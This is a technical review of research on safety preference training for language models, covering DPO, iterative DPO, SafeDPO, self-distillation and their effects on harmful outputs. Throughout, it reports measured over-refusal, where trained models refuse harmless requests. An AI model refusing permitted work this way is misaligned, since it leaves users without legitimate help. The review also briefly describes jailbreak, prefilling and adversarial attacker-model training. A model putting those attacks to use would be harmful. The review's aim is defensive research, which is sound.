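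Keeping the upward push on the refusal at full strength should help most when the negative is unlike what the model would write. In the four-answer example, a DPO step against the foreign guide lowers the probability of the model's own guide from 60% to 40%. A step of the same size that only imitates the refusal lowers it from 60% to 32%, because raising the refusal alone takes probability mainly from the most likely alternative. DOOR's updates are close to this kind of imitation once its push against the harmful answer has faded.

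DOOR's data also avoids the shortage of harmful samples that left so many pairs with two refusals. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of each model on a small set of harmful answers until it complied with harmful requests, then used this "jailbroken" copy to write the negatives. The original model wrote the chosen refusals, so these were on-policy, and people checked the pairs. The negatives were, strictly speaking, off-policy, but they came from a close variant of the model being trained.

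A weighted version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing, such as "Sorry" or a "However" that turns a harmful answer around. It finds these tokens by comparing the reference model with a second model that has already learned to refuse. Each token's weight is the ratio of its probability under the second model to its probability under the reference model, raised to the power $1/\tau$. A smaller $\tau$ makes the weights vary more. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a model trained with DPO as the second model, so they use DPO to find the important tokens but not to decide how strongly to train on them. Extra weight on a refusal's opening words would address the weakness that Menezes and colleagues suspect in their own DPO runs.

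Zhao and colleagues tested the methods on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Both versions of DOOR substantially lowered attack success rates, especially for prefilling attacks and attacks that add an optimised string of characters to the request. The gains were smaller against conversations that lead up to a harmful request over several turns. DPO lowered the probability of safe tokens in these experiments, which suggests that displacement can occur even when each pair contrasts a refusal with a harmful answer.

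Training on partly written harmful answers probably explains some of the success against prefilling, since it closely resembles the attack. To account for this, the researchers also trained the SFT, NPO and DPO baselines on such answers. But their experiments compare training objectives and don't vary who wrote the negatives. They can't show whether DOOR would do even better with harmful answers sampled from the model itself, or whether its separate refusal objective makes the source of the negatives less important.

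## Does sampling new responses after every round make models safer?

Sampling new responses every round made the model safer in the best-known experiment. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with iterative DPO, sampling and labeling new responses before each round, and the model ended up giving safe answers 99.9% of the time. But ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset reached 95.8% after they removed the pairs that didn't contrast a safe answer with a harmful one. Iterative DPO also involved a reward model, more training and a new reference model each round, so the new negative examples may explain only part of the gain.

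### How iterative and online DPO work

Iterative DPO repeats five steps.

1. The current model writes several responses to each prompt.
2. A reward model or another judge scores them.
3. The developer pairs a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one, usually the best with the worst.
4. DPO trains the model on these pairs.
5. The trained model writes the responses for the next round. In many versions it also becomes the new reference model.

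*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) describes the typical version, in which the developer first trains the judge on an existing preference dataset. Each round then uses a different portion of the prompts, so if there are three rounds, each uses a third.

Online DPO shortens each round, in the extreme case to a single update. The model writes two responses to each prompt in a small batch, and a judge picks the better one. Training takes one step, and the updated model then responds to the next batch. The pairs are therefore always on-policy in Guo and colleagues' strict sense. Human annotators can't keep up with this pace, so the labels have to come from a model.

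### Why negatives go stale and then run out

Suppose a model answers the lock question with a refusal 30% of the time, one wording of the guide 50% of the time, a second wording 10% of the time, and something else the remaining 10%. The developer samples a harmful answer, gets the first wording, and trains against it. If DPO raises the refusal's logit by 2 and lowers the first wording's by 2, the refusal's probability rises to 89%, the first wording's falls to 2.7%, and the second wording's falls only to 4.0%.

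The second wording now makes up 60% of the harmful answers, up from 17% before training, but it isn't in the training data. More training on the stored pair would mostly lower the probability of a guide that the model has nearly stopped writing. A new round of sampling would produce examples of the second wording to train against. In a real model, training against one wording also makes similar ones less likely, so stored negatives stay useful for longer than this example suggests.

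Resampling works less well as training succeeds, because the model gives fewer harmful answers to use as negative examples. *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* (2025) describes this problem in the iterative training of medical chatbots. After the developers discarded unusable pairs, they typically had only a fraction of the original data left for DPO, and the amount varied from cycle to cycle.

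To fix this, they began each cycle with KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), which learns from single responses marked as good or bad. KTO can use a safe response even when there is no harmful one to pair with it, so its training set stayed the same size. They then refined the model with DPO on whatever pairs were available.

### The SafeRLHF experiment

Xu and colleagues used SafeRLHF, an earlier release of the PKU-SafeRLHF data in which each pair has separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They preferred the more helpful response when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They started from a Llama-2-7B model trained with SFT on the Alpaca instructions.

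The iterative runs began with a further round of SFT on the dataset's safe responses. The resulting model wrote new responses, a learned reward model labelled them, and each round's trained model became the reference model for the next. The safety and helpfulness scores in the table come from models that were not used in training, and helpfulness is scored relative to a model that the dataset's creators had released.

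| Training | Safe answers (%) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca instructions | 41.6 | −2.62 |
| DPO on the fixed pairs | 55.4 | −4.19 |
| DPO on the fixed pairs, after SFT on safe responses | 71.8 | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8 | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8 | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7 | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 99.7 | −3.27 |
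| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 99.9 | −3.26 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 99.9 | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5 | 1.69 |
| PPO, after SFT on safe responses | 99.6 | 4.47 |

The extra SFT added 16.4 points to DPO's safety rate. This training reduced the distribution mismatch by bringing the model closer to the dataset. It also taught the model to give safe answers, so the better match may not explain the whole gain.

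Filtering raised the rate by another 24 points, closing about 85% of the gap between DPO on the unfiltered pairs and the best iterative result. The negatives were still old responses from other models, but every remaining pair contrasted a safe answer with a harmful one.

After one round, training on self-generated pairs did better than training on the unfiltered dataset but worse than training on the filtered one. It overtook the filtered data only after the second round. No run included a second round on the filtered pairs with a new reference model, so it is unclear how much of the second-round improvement came from the new samples.

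By the third round, there was little left to learn from harmful answers. If a fraction $s$ of a model's answers are safe, two independent samples contain one safe and one harmful answer at most

$$2s(1-s)$$

of the time. The model that began the iterative runs was probably the SFT model that Xu and colleagues list elsewhere with a safety rate of 52.1%, which gives about 50%. The figure falls to 23% after the first round and 0.6% after the second. In the last two rounds, training must mostly have ranked safe answers against each other. The average harmfulness score still improved, from −8.83 to −11.07, but this could mean that the refusals became more emphatic.

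Training on pairs of refusals made Razin and colleagues' models less safe, but it did not have that effect here. One possible reason is that these models had already seen many clear contrasts in earlier rounds. Another is that the reward model, which was trained on safety labels, scored the firmer refusals higher.

Iterative DPO remained much less helpful than PPO, and since both train on fresh samples, sampling can't explain the difference. DPO on data without pairs of two safe or two unsafe responses had almost the same helpfulness score as the fourth iterative round. With only the pairs of two unsafe responses removed, DPO scored far better on helpfulness but gave safe answers only 80.8% of the time. The model had evidently learned to be helpful from the pairs of two safe responses. Without those pairs, PPO's helpfulness fell to −8.04, and the model often declined to answer.

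The main safety result held for the older Llama-1-7B, where DPO reached 93.1%, iterative DPO 100% and PPO 98.6%. But resampling failed on programming problems, even though test cases gave almost perfect labels. On introductory problems, iterative DPO lowered a 34-billion-parameter model's success rate from 38.6% to 34.2%, while PPO raised it to 44.4%. This suggests that fresh samples and accurate labels are not always enough, which Menezes and colleagues also found in safety training.

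### What changes when the reference model is replaced

DPO normally limits how far a model can move from its starting point. Replacing the reference model after each round relaxes that limit. If a round finds the best model for a reward $r$, starting from $\pi_k$, the result is proportional to $\pi_k e^{r/\beta}$. After $K$ rounds with the same reward,

$$\pi_K(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{K r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

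A single round with $\beta$ divided by $K$ would produce the same model. Suppose the refusal to the lock question scores 0.2 more than the guide, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the model starts out half as likely to refuse as to give the guide. One round makes the refusal 3.7 times as likely as the guide, and four rounds make it about 1,500 times as likely. If every round used the original reference model, the ratio would stay at 3.7.

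Some of the improvement in the SafeRLHF experiment could therefore come from looser limits on the model. When Xu and colleagues tried smaller values of $\beta$ for ordinary DPO on HH-RLHF, halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 hardly changed the reward. This suggests a looser limit doesn't help much by itself, but they didn't test its effect on safety rates.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, advise against replacing the reference model because, as the rounds continue, the model concentrates on whichever response the judge scores highest. In safety training, that response may be a stock refusal, even to requests that deserve a better answer.

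The chat experiments show the effect only weakly. REBEL, a related method that replaces the reference model, reached a win rate of 43.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0 in its third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. The win rate of a corrected version rose steadily to 44.1%.

### What theory predicts

Kim, Yun and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to resample. Their analysis centres on coverage, which measures how well the sampled responses represent the differences that matter for the target model. If the target gives several kinds of refusal that the starting model almost never writes, the starting model's samples contain little information about which of those refusals are better.

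Let $C$ be a number that grows as coverage gets worse, $R$ a limit on the distance between the starting model and the target, and $\varepsilon$ the error that the developer will accept. Leaving out constants and some smaller factors, the numbers of labelled pairs needed in the worst case are

$$n_{\text{fixed}}\gtrsim\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{on-policy}}\approx\max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

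With $C=1{,}000$, $R=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, fixed sampling needs about 100,000 pairs and on-policy sampling about 3,900. Fixed sampling needs more pairs because its coverage stays poor throughout. With on-policy sampling, each batch moves the model closer to the target, so the next batch has better coverage.

The result relies on the strong assumptions that the judge follows the true preferences and that the model belongs to a simple mathematical family that contains the target. If the judge is wrong, the model converges on the judge's preferences. The error also measures the model's overall distance from the target, so a rare harmful answer adds little to it.

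Under the theory, self-generated data isn't always better. The bound for fixed data assumes that the starting model wrote the responses. If another model wrote them, the bound depends on that model's coverage instead, which could be much better. For a model that almost never refuses, a dataset of other models' refusals may be a more informative starting point. Kim, Yun and colleagues propose a sampler that takes half its data from the current model and half from a fixed distribution designed in advance, and in their theory it needs only two rounds.

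Their summarisation experiment comes close to isolating the effect of resampling. One copy of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained for five rounds, on new responses each time, while another made five passes through the first round's responses. The same reward model labelled the responses for both. Averaged over five runs, the resampled model kept improving, whereas the other levelled off early and got worse after the first pass. On general chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate rose from 32.0% to 41.3% after three passes of off-policy training and to 45.4% after three on-policy rounds. Off-policy training therefore achieved roughly two-thirds of the on-policy improvement, though neither experiment measured safety.

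### Which models benefit from their own samples?

Sun and colleagues found that Zephyr did better with a public dataset at first and with its own responses later. But the much weaker Phi-2 did better with the dataset throughout, and a first round on its own responses made it slightly worse.

The researchers attribute these differences to two stages of training. At first the model rarely writes good responses, so it needs varied examples from other sources. Later it can produce good responses itself, and the quality of the examples matters more than their variety.

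To separate the effects of response quality and source, Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on responses that Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote. These responses were better than the dataset's but less varied. Training on them in the first round raised the win rate by 5.4 points, about as much as training on Zephyr's own responses and far less than the 12.7 points from training on the dataset. The table shows the second-round results after a first round on the dataset.

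| Source of second-round pairs | Gain in win rate (points) |
|---|---|
| Public dataset | 3.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8.6 |
| Zephyr itself | 12.5 |

Zephyr's own responses worked better than the dataset's, and another model's responses achieved almost 60% of that improvement. Much of the apparent benefit of on-policy sampling can therefore come from better responses, though Zephyr's own samples still worked best in this case.

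The researchers turned their explanation into a test for when to start sampling. For each prompt, a judge compares two of the model's responses with two from the dataset. If the model's responses win more often, the next round should use them. The model's responses won 62% of comparisons for Llama-3 and 23% for Phi-2, and Zephyr's share rose from 40% to 66% after a round of training on the dataset. The test isn't always right. For example, after a first round of training on its own responses, Zephyr won 58% of comparisons but still gained more from the dataset.

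In the SafeRLHF experiment, the model similarly learned from the dataset's safe responses before training on its own responses. This probably made the first iterative round more productive, because a model that seldom answers safely can't produce many good chosen responses.

Relying too heavily on self-generated data can also destabilise training, according to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). When Sun and colleagues replaced DPO with SLiC-HF, another method that learns from preference pairs, Llama-3's win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7% in an on-policy round that followed a round of training on the dataset.

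### Keeping the judge and dropping the sampling

Iterative DPO usually has a separate reward model, while ordinary DPO doesn't. Zhang, Zhou and Cai suspected that this explained part of the difference between the two methods. A reward model trained only on the original pairs can't add information to them, but it can extract the information better. In their tests, a reward model judged new responses more accurately than a DPO model of the same size trained on the same pairs. Unlike the DPO model, the reward model could not memorise randomly flipped labels, so it was less likely to fit noise.

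Their method, DP3O, trains a reward model on the fixed dataset and uses its confidence to soften the labels. If the reward model gives the chosen response a probability $\hat p$ of being better, the pair's weight in the update changes from $1-\sigma(\beta m)$ to

$$\alpha+(1-\alpha)\hat p-\sigma(\beta m).$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how much to trust the original label. With $\alpha=1$ this is ordinary DPO, which always pushes the margin wider. With $\alpha=0$, $\hat p=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, the weight reaches zero at a margin of about 4 and then turns negative, so training stops separating two responses that the reward model scores almost equally.

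The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on HH-RLHF prompts, with labels from a larger reward model that stood in for human judgement. They flipped some labels at random. The table gives win rates averaged over comparisons with the starting model and the dataset's chosen responses.

| Method | Correct labels (%) | 30% flipped (%) | 45% flipped (%) | Training time, correct labels (hours) |
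|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 0.92 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.2 | 40.9 | 19.3 | – |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.8 | 44.2 | 12.8 | – |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 2.67 |

With correct labels, DP3O closed half the gap between DPO and the third round of iterative DPO without sampling any new responses. The other half could be due to the new samples or to the way iterative DPO pairs the best response with the worst. Iterative DPO did better than DP3O by almost 5 points, though Zhang, Zhou and Cai call the two methods comparable.

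The ranking of the methods changed with noisy labels. At 30% noise, iterative DPO still improved from round to round but finished behind DP3O. At 45%, each round made the model worse, because the judge had learned almost nothing useful and its mistakes accumulated.

Safety labels are probably closer to the first case. BeaverTails annotators agreed on 61% of harmlessness rankings. If two annotators make independent mistakes at the same rate, 61% agreement implies an error rate of about 27%. Sampling new responses after every round should still help at that error rate, but there would be less margin for the judge to be less accurate on the model's new responses than on the old ones it learned from.

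### How far can fixed data go?

The strongest case against resampling comes from methods that make better use of safety labels. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, start with pairs in which one response is marked as more helpful and each has its own safety label. They keep a pair if the preferred response is safe. If only the other response is safe, they swap the two, and if neither is safe, they drop the pair. The loss then adds a safety margin $\Delta$ to pairs that contrast a safe response with an unsafe one:

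$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(\beta m-\Delta).$$

The weight of such a pair is $\sigma(\Delta-\beta m)$. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\Delta=5$, it starts at 0.99 and is still 0.5 when $m$ reaches 50, whereas ordinary DPO would have reduced it to less than 0.01 by then. The model therefore keeps training on old safety pairs long after it would have effectively stopped under DPO.

A 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model trained this way gave safe responses about 97% of the time according to a scoring model, and 100% according to GPT-4. Human raters compared it with a model trained with SafeRLHF, a method that shares the dataset's name. SafeRLHF uses PPO, so it samples new responses throughout training.

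| Method | Safety (human rating) | Helpfulness (human rating) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.430 | 0.868 |
| SafeRLHF (PPO) | 0.932 | 0.497 |
| SafeDPO | 0.943 | 0.499 |

The difference between SafeRLHF and SafeDPO on these 100 prompts, with two responses each, is well within chance. SafeDPO, trained on fixed data with good labels, thus matched a method that samples continuously. All of SafeDPO's responses to XSTest's unsafe prompts were safe, compared with 84.5% of SafeRLHF's, but SafeDPO also refused 12.4% of the harmless prompts, compared with 3.2% for SafeRLHF.

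Most of SafeDPO's safety seems to come from relabelling. SafeDPO had a high rate of safe responses even with the margin $\Delta$ set to zero, and adding the margin to ordinary DPO didn't produce comparable safety. Removing only the pairs whose preferred response was unsafe wasn't enough either, as the resulting model gave safe responses to only 26.5% of XSTest's unsafe prompts.

SafeDPO with a zero margin uses the same rules as Xu and colleagues' SafeRLHF experiment after they removed the pairs in which both responses were unsafe. Yet Xu and colleagues' model reached only 80.8%. The two studies started from different SFT models, and other training details may have differed too. Results from a single recipe are therefore a poor guide to what training on fixed data can achieve.

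The Alpaca results may also make off-policy data look more effective than it is. Alpaca models generated responses for the PKU datasets, and Kim, Kim and colleagues ran SFT on this data before preference training, so the negatives were probably closer to the model's own outputs than they would be for a modern chat model. However, models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters trained with the method gave safe responses 95.5% to 97.9% of the time.

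*BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) generalises this approach to a family of loss functions that includes SafeDPO's. The weight on a pair never exceeds 1 in SafeDPO, but BSO's preferred loss lets it grow much larger when a safe response is paired with an unsafe one and the model hasn't yet separated them by the required margin. On Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, this loss produced safer and more helpful models than both SafeDPO and the PPO-based SafeRLHF. On the smaller model, however, too much extra weight made both safety and helpfulness collapse.

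Neither method was tested against iterative DPO, and neither requires old data. A developer could apply SafeDPO's relabelling to fresh samples in each round to test whether resampling still helps once the labels and the loss are good.

### New prompts as well as new responses

Each round can also use new prompts. In adversarial training, an attacking model writes requests meant to draw harmful answers from the target model, and a judge grades the answers. Training then alternates between the target, which trains on its failures, and the attacker, which trains on the requests that worked.

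Adding new requests each round addresses the shortage of harmful samples. A model that refuses 999 of 1,000 familiar requests may still fail on a tenth of new ones, and its answers to those are on-policy as long as training uses the same prompts that produced them. But new requests also make the results harder to interpret, because any improvement in safety may come from the wider range of requests rather than the fresh responses. Egida reported large gains from jailbreak prompts in a single round of DPO, without resampling. To measure the contribution of fresh responses, an experiment would have to use the same new prompts for two models and train only one of them on its latest answers.

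The attacker can also settle on a narrow set of tricks. The target then learns to resist those tricks but remains vulnerable to others, so its success rate against the attacker overstates its safety. Measuring its safety accurately requires testing it on attacks from outside the training loop.

### What each round costs

In Zhang, Zhou and Cai's experiment, three rounds of iterative DPO took almost three times as long as ordinary DPO, and DP3O took 42% less time than iterative DPO. Training small models on fixed data can be very quick. On one high-end processor, Nguyen and colleagues needed about 20 minutes for a half-billion-parameter model and 45 minutes for a 3-billion-parameter one.

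The effort needed to obtain a useful harmful example rises much faster than the effort needed to run a round. Suppose a developer samples four responses to each of 10,000 prompts in every round, and the model's safety improves as it did in the SafeRLHF experiment.

| Round | Harmful answers before the round (%) | Harmful answers among 40,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9 | 19,160 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 5,320 |
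| 3 | 0.3 | 120 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 40 |

The last two rounds use half the sampling budget but supply less than 1% of the harmful answers. Labelling also becomes harder. In the fourth round, a classifier with Llama Guard 2's error rates would catch about 35 of the 40 harmful answers but would also flag about 4,400 safe ones. People or a stronger model would then have to check more than 100 flagged answers to find each harmful one.

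## How does the choice affect harmless requests and other abilities?

Training on safety pairs can make a model refuse too much, because the chosen response is usually a refusal and no pair shows a harmless request answered well.

Suppose a model's log-odds of refusing a request are $a+bh$, where $h$ is how dangerous the request looks, from 0 to 1, $a$ is the model's general tendency to refuse, and $b$ is its sensitivity to danger. Let $a=-4$ and $b=3$ before training. If every training prompt has $h=1$, the gradient is the same for $a$ and $b$, so training that raises the log-odds on these prompts by 4 adds 2 to each.

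| Request | $h$ | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| how to get into a neighbour's flat | 1 | 27% | 95% |
| how to kill a frozen process | 0.5 | 8% | 62% |
| how to bake bread | 0 | 2% | 12% |

Harmless requests that sound dangerous suffer most. Adding harmless prompts with ordinary answers as the chosen responses would push $a$ back down.

The problem can be even worse in real models. López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on refusals of political manipulation requests. Unsafe responses on three general benchmarks fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts rose from 2% to 74%. Qwen3-8B had written the refusals it was trained on. The 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on Egida had the same problem with refusals from outside sources, so neither self-generated nor outside refusals prevent a model from refusing harmless requests.

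On-policy negatives might cause more over-refusal than negatives from another model. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared a small Qwen model's predictions with and without a safety instruction, token by token, on answers the model had written to 500 harmful prompts. The predictions differed most in the first ten tokens, especially on openers such as "Here" and "Sure". Harmless answers often begin with the same words. Training against an on-policy negative lowers the probability of the model's own openers, whereas another model's answer may begin differently. Testing whether this increases over-refusal would require keeping the refusals fixed and changing only the negatives.

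### Human-written and self-generated refusals

The *Index SLM Technical Report* describes two ways of getting chosen responses to unsafe requests for Index-1.9B, a small Chinese–English model from the video platform Bilibili. Human-written refusals had made the model refuse too much, so the developers tried refusals that the SFT model wrote when a system prompt instructed it to refuse. The rejected responses apparently came from the SFT model in both cases, so the comparison is only about the chosen responses.

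According to the developers, the human-written refusals also caused catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training. The self-generated refusals caused neither problem, so the developers adopted them.

They attribute the difference to perplexity, which measures how unexpected a model finds a text. For a response of $T$ tokens it is

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big).$$

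The human-written refusals had high perplexity under the SFT model, and the developers say that forcing the model towards them caused the damage.

In DPO, the chosen response's perplexity limits how far its log-probability can rise, although the loss has no perplexity term. A 40-token refusal has a log-probability of about −28 at a perplexity of 2 and −120 at a perplexity of 20. Log-probabilities can't exceed zero, so making the refusal more likely can add at most about 28 to the margin in the first case and 120 in the second. With $\beta=0.1$, a pair loses almost all its weight at a margin of 50. Training can reach that margin just by making the higher-perplexity refusal more likely, but with the lower-perplexity refusal, at least 22 must come from making the harmful answer less likely.

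This fits the developers' explanation, but the refusals also differed in content. In the report's example, a user asks how to create a computer virus. The human-written refusal apologises and invites another question, without mentioning viruses. The self-generated one explains why viruses are harmful and suggests ways to protect a computer. The human-written refusal would fit any request, so a model could easily learn to use it everywhere. Specific human-written refusals might have worked as well as the model's own.

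The report gives no refusal rates or forgetting scores for either scheme. Its only before-and-after figures compare the SFT model with the final DPO model on more than 300 in-house prompts, none in a safety category. The average score rose from 2.295 to 2.318 out of 3, with a gain in writing and a small loss in knowledge. Safety was only one of three aims of the DPO training, so these figures can't isolate the effect of either kind of refusal.

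### Fewer false refusals in Hausa

Adding DPO after SFT seemed to eliminate over-refusal in a study of Hausa, a West African language. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Hausa translations of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. Human editors corrected 3,000 of the translations, and another 7,000 were unedited Google Translate output. The researchers ran SFT on the chosen responses, then DPO on the pairs.

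Gemini, a Google model, judged the answers to 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. It counted every model as refusing all the harmful prompts. The other scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Training | False refusals (%) | Helpfulness | Language quality on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 0.256 | 0.021 |
| SFT, corrected data | 40.5 | 0.180 | 0.238 |
| SFT then DPO, corrected data | 11.0 | 0.255 | 0.023 |
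| SFT, all data | 24.5 | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| SFT then DPO, all data | 11.0 | 0.235 | 0.036 |

The rejected responses were off-policy. Alpaca models had written them in English, and translation moved them even further from what Qwen would write. No run used Qwen's own harmful answers, so the result can't show which source causes less over-refusal.

This result may not show that DPO taught the model to recognise harmless requests, either. After DPO, the scores were almost back to those of the untrained model, which wrote very poor Hausa. Both DPO models answered a simple factual question in Chinese, as the untrained model had. They also rambled about a shop instead of refusing to explain how to steal candles from it. The perfect refusal rate therefore includes answers that were harmless only because they were incoherent.

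Lemofouet and colleagues suggest that DPO rewards the relative preference between two responses, not fluency. That could explain some decline, but it is surprising that the model went back to behaving like the untrained one. The same pattern would appear if DPO had accidentally started from the untrained model instead of the SFT model, so the starting weights would be worth checking.

The false-refusal figures also conflict with the helpfulness scores. The judge was supposed to label each answer to a harmless prompt as helpful, partly helpful or refused, with half a point for partial help. A model that refused 11% of prompts would then score at least 0.445, but the DPO models scored 0.255 and 0.235. The fall in refusals from 40.5% to 11.0% is therefore weak evidence for any method of preventing over-refusal.

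The 7,000 uncorrected pairs helped SFT but not DPO. Lemofouet and colleagues explain that both responses in each pair were safe, so the pairs gave SFT more varied wording to imitate but gave DPO little information about how safe and harmful answers differ.

### Training on the model's own answers without rejected responses

On-policy self-distillation doesn't use preference pairs. The model writes an answer, and a frozen copy of it acts as a teacher. The teacher sees the same prompt with an added instruction, such as to refuse harmful requests. At each token of the model's answer, training moves the model's prediction towards the teacher's. For a model answer $y$ and teacher instruction $c$, the basic loss is

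$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$.

Suppose the model begins its answer to the lock question with "First,". It then gives "insert" a probability of 0.70 and "I", the start of a refusal, 0.01. The teacher gives them 0.20 and 0.50. A gradient step of size 1 on the logits changes each logit by the teacher's probability minus the model's, so the logit for "insert" falls by 0.50 and the logit for "I" rises by 0.49.

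The method therefore has no rejected response, but it still makes the harmful continuation the model was about to write less likely. Like DOOR, it trains the model to recover from a bad opening.

Fu and colleagues' version, OPSA, gives the teacher a separate instruction for harmless prompts that encourages helpful answers. They compared OPSA with two kinds of SFT on prompts from the same dataset, SafeChain. One used the dataset's responses, which came from a 70-billion-parameter model. The other used the model's own safe responses, collected before training with Lee and colleagues' ThinkSafe method. The table averages the results for five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The reasoning score is the average across mathematics, science and programming tests.

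| Training | Source of responses | Harmful responses (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.1 | 0.7 | 68.3 |
| SFT | larger model | 41.3 | 1.6 | 63.8 |
| SFT (ThinkSafe) | own, sampled once | 17.2 | 9.9 | 64.8 |
| OPSA | own, sampled during training | 12.5 | 7.0 | 67.9 |

OPSA was safer than ThinkSafe and kept most of the models' reasoning ability. Both methods trained on the models' own responses and caused more over-refusal than SFT on outside responses, but SFT left the models far less safe. OPSA's advantage over ThinkSafe on harmless requests varied. On Qwen3-1.7B, over-refusal was 11.9% with OPSA and 4.6% with ThinkSafe. On XSTest alone, OPSA was slightly worse than ThinkSafe on average.

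Fu and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with OPSA to isolate the effect of on-policy training, but the two methods also use different losses. ThinkSafe trains the model to imitate one chosen token at each position, while OPSA uses the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Applying OPSA's loss to stored responses would separate the effect of the loss from the effect of on-policy training.

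The teacher's instruction also matters. Fu and colleagues measured how often each candidate instruction turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. The three instructions they tested in training had success rates from 9% to 78%, and the models became safer as the rate rose. Fresh samples are of limited use if the teacher corrects them badly, as are on-policy pairs with bad labels.

### EOPSA: correcting only a few tokens

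Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *EOPSA* that most of the training in self-distillation goes to unhelpful corrections. The teacher is less able to steer an answer back towards safety once the model has written a long harmful opening. Many of its corrections also affect style, such as which ordinary words the model uses.

EOPSA addresses these problems in two steps:

- **Limit the length of the answer.** Every 50 updates, the researchers test whether the teacher can rescue answers after openings of 128, 256 and 1,024 tokens. Training uses the longest length at which it succeeds at least 75% of the time.
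- **Correct only tokens related to safety.** Before training, a language model helps build lists of words that signal a change of direction, a check of the user's intent, or a risk. Training updates the model only where its top prediction and the teacher's differ in one of these ways, such as "First" against "But". This leaves about 2% of tokens.

The table averages results for Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. STAR-1 is SFT on a stronger model's answers. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method, samples from the current model and uses automatic judges to reward good answers.

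| Training | Safe responses (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 | 0.9 | 68.0 |
| STAR-1 | 91.0 | 21.7 | 65.4 |
| ThinkSafe | 81.0 | 3.2 | 66.4 |
| GRPO | 88.1 | 9.7 | 65.9 |
| OPSA | 92.9 | 9.9 | 66.4 |
| EOPSA | 95.1 | 9.0 | 67.6 |

EOPSA was the safest and preserved reasoning best, but over-refusal still rose about tenfold. For the DeepSeek model, over-refusal reached 14.6%, compared with 4.2% for ThinkSafe. It probably rose because EOPSA's published objective averages over harmful prompts only, which leaves the same gap as a dataset made entirely of refusals. On larger Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, more than 99% of responses were safe and average reasoning scores changed by about half a point or less, but over-refusal rose from 1.6% to 6.6% on the 14-billion model and from 1.4% to 7.4% on the 32-billion model.

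The choice of tokens affected safety in an ablation by Liu and colleagues, which limited answers to 128 tokens and trained on 2% of the positions. Average safety was 80.4% with random positions, 85.3% with the positions where model and teacher differed most, and 90.0% with positions chosen using EOPSA's word lists. All three runs used fresh samples from the model, so on-policy sampling can't explain the differences.

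### Harmless prompts close to the boundary

López-Ávila and colleagues also used self-generated data but collected it before training. They instructed Qwen3-8B to refuse each harmful political prompt and checked the responses with a classifier. After one attempt, about 20% of prompts still lacked an acceptable refusal, so they retried with stronger instructions until only 0.2% did.

The model was trained to imitate the refusals while keeping its predictions on harmless prompts close to the original model's. Some of the harmless prompts came from "boundary pairs", which match a harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject. For example, one pair matches a harmless question about the Australian Border Force's role in a refugee policy with a harmful request for a text condemning the force's actions as malicious. Unlike a preference pair, which contrasts two responses to the same prompt,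 a boundary pair contrasts two prompts that should get different responses.

Adding about 5,000 harmless boundary prompts lowered refusals of new harmless ones from 32.9% to 4.2%. Refusals of the harmful prompts paired with them fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. A similar change on a DeepSeek model lowered false refusals from 82.0% to 28.7%. These effects are much larger than the differences between two runs with different random seeds.

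The evidence that the model should write the harmless answers itself is weaker. XSTest results differed by up to 8 points between seeds, so much of the 10-point drop in over-refusal in one of the two earlier comparisons could be due to chance. The researchers report no mathematics or programming scores, so the effect on other abilities is unknown.

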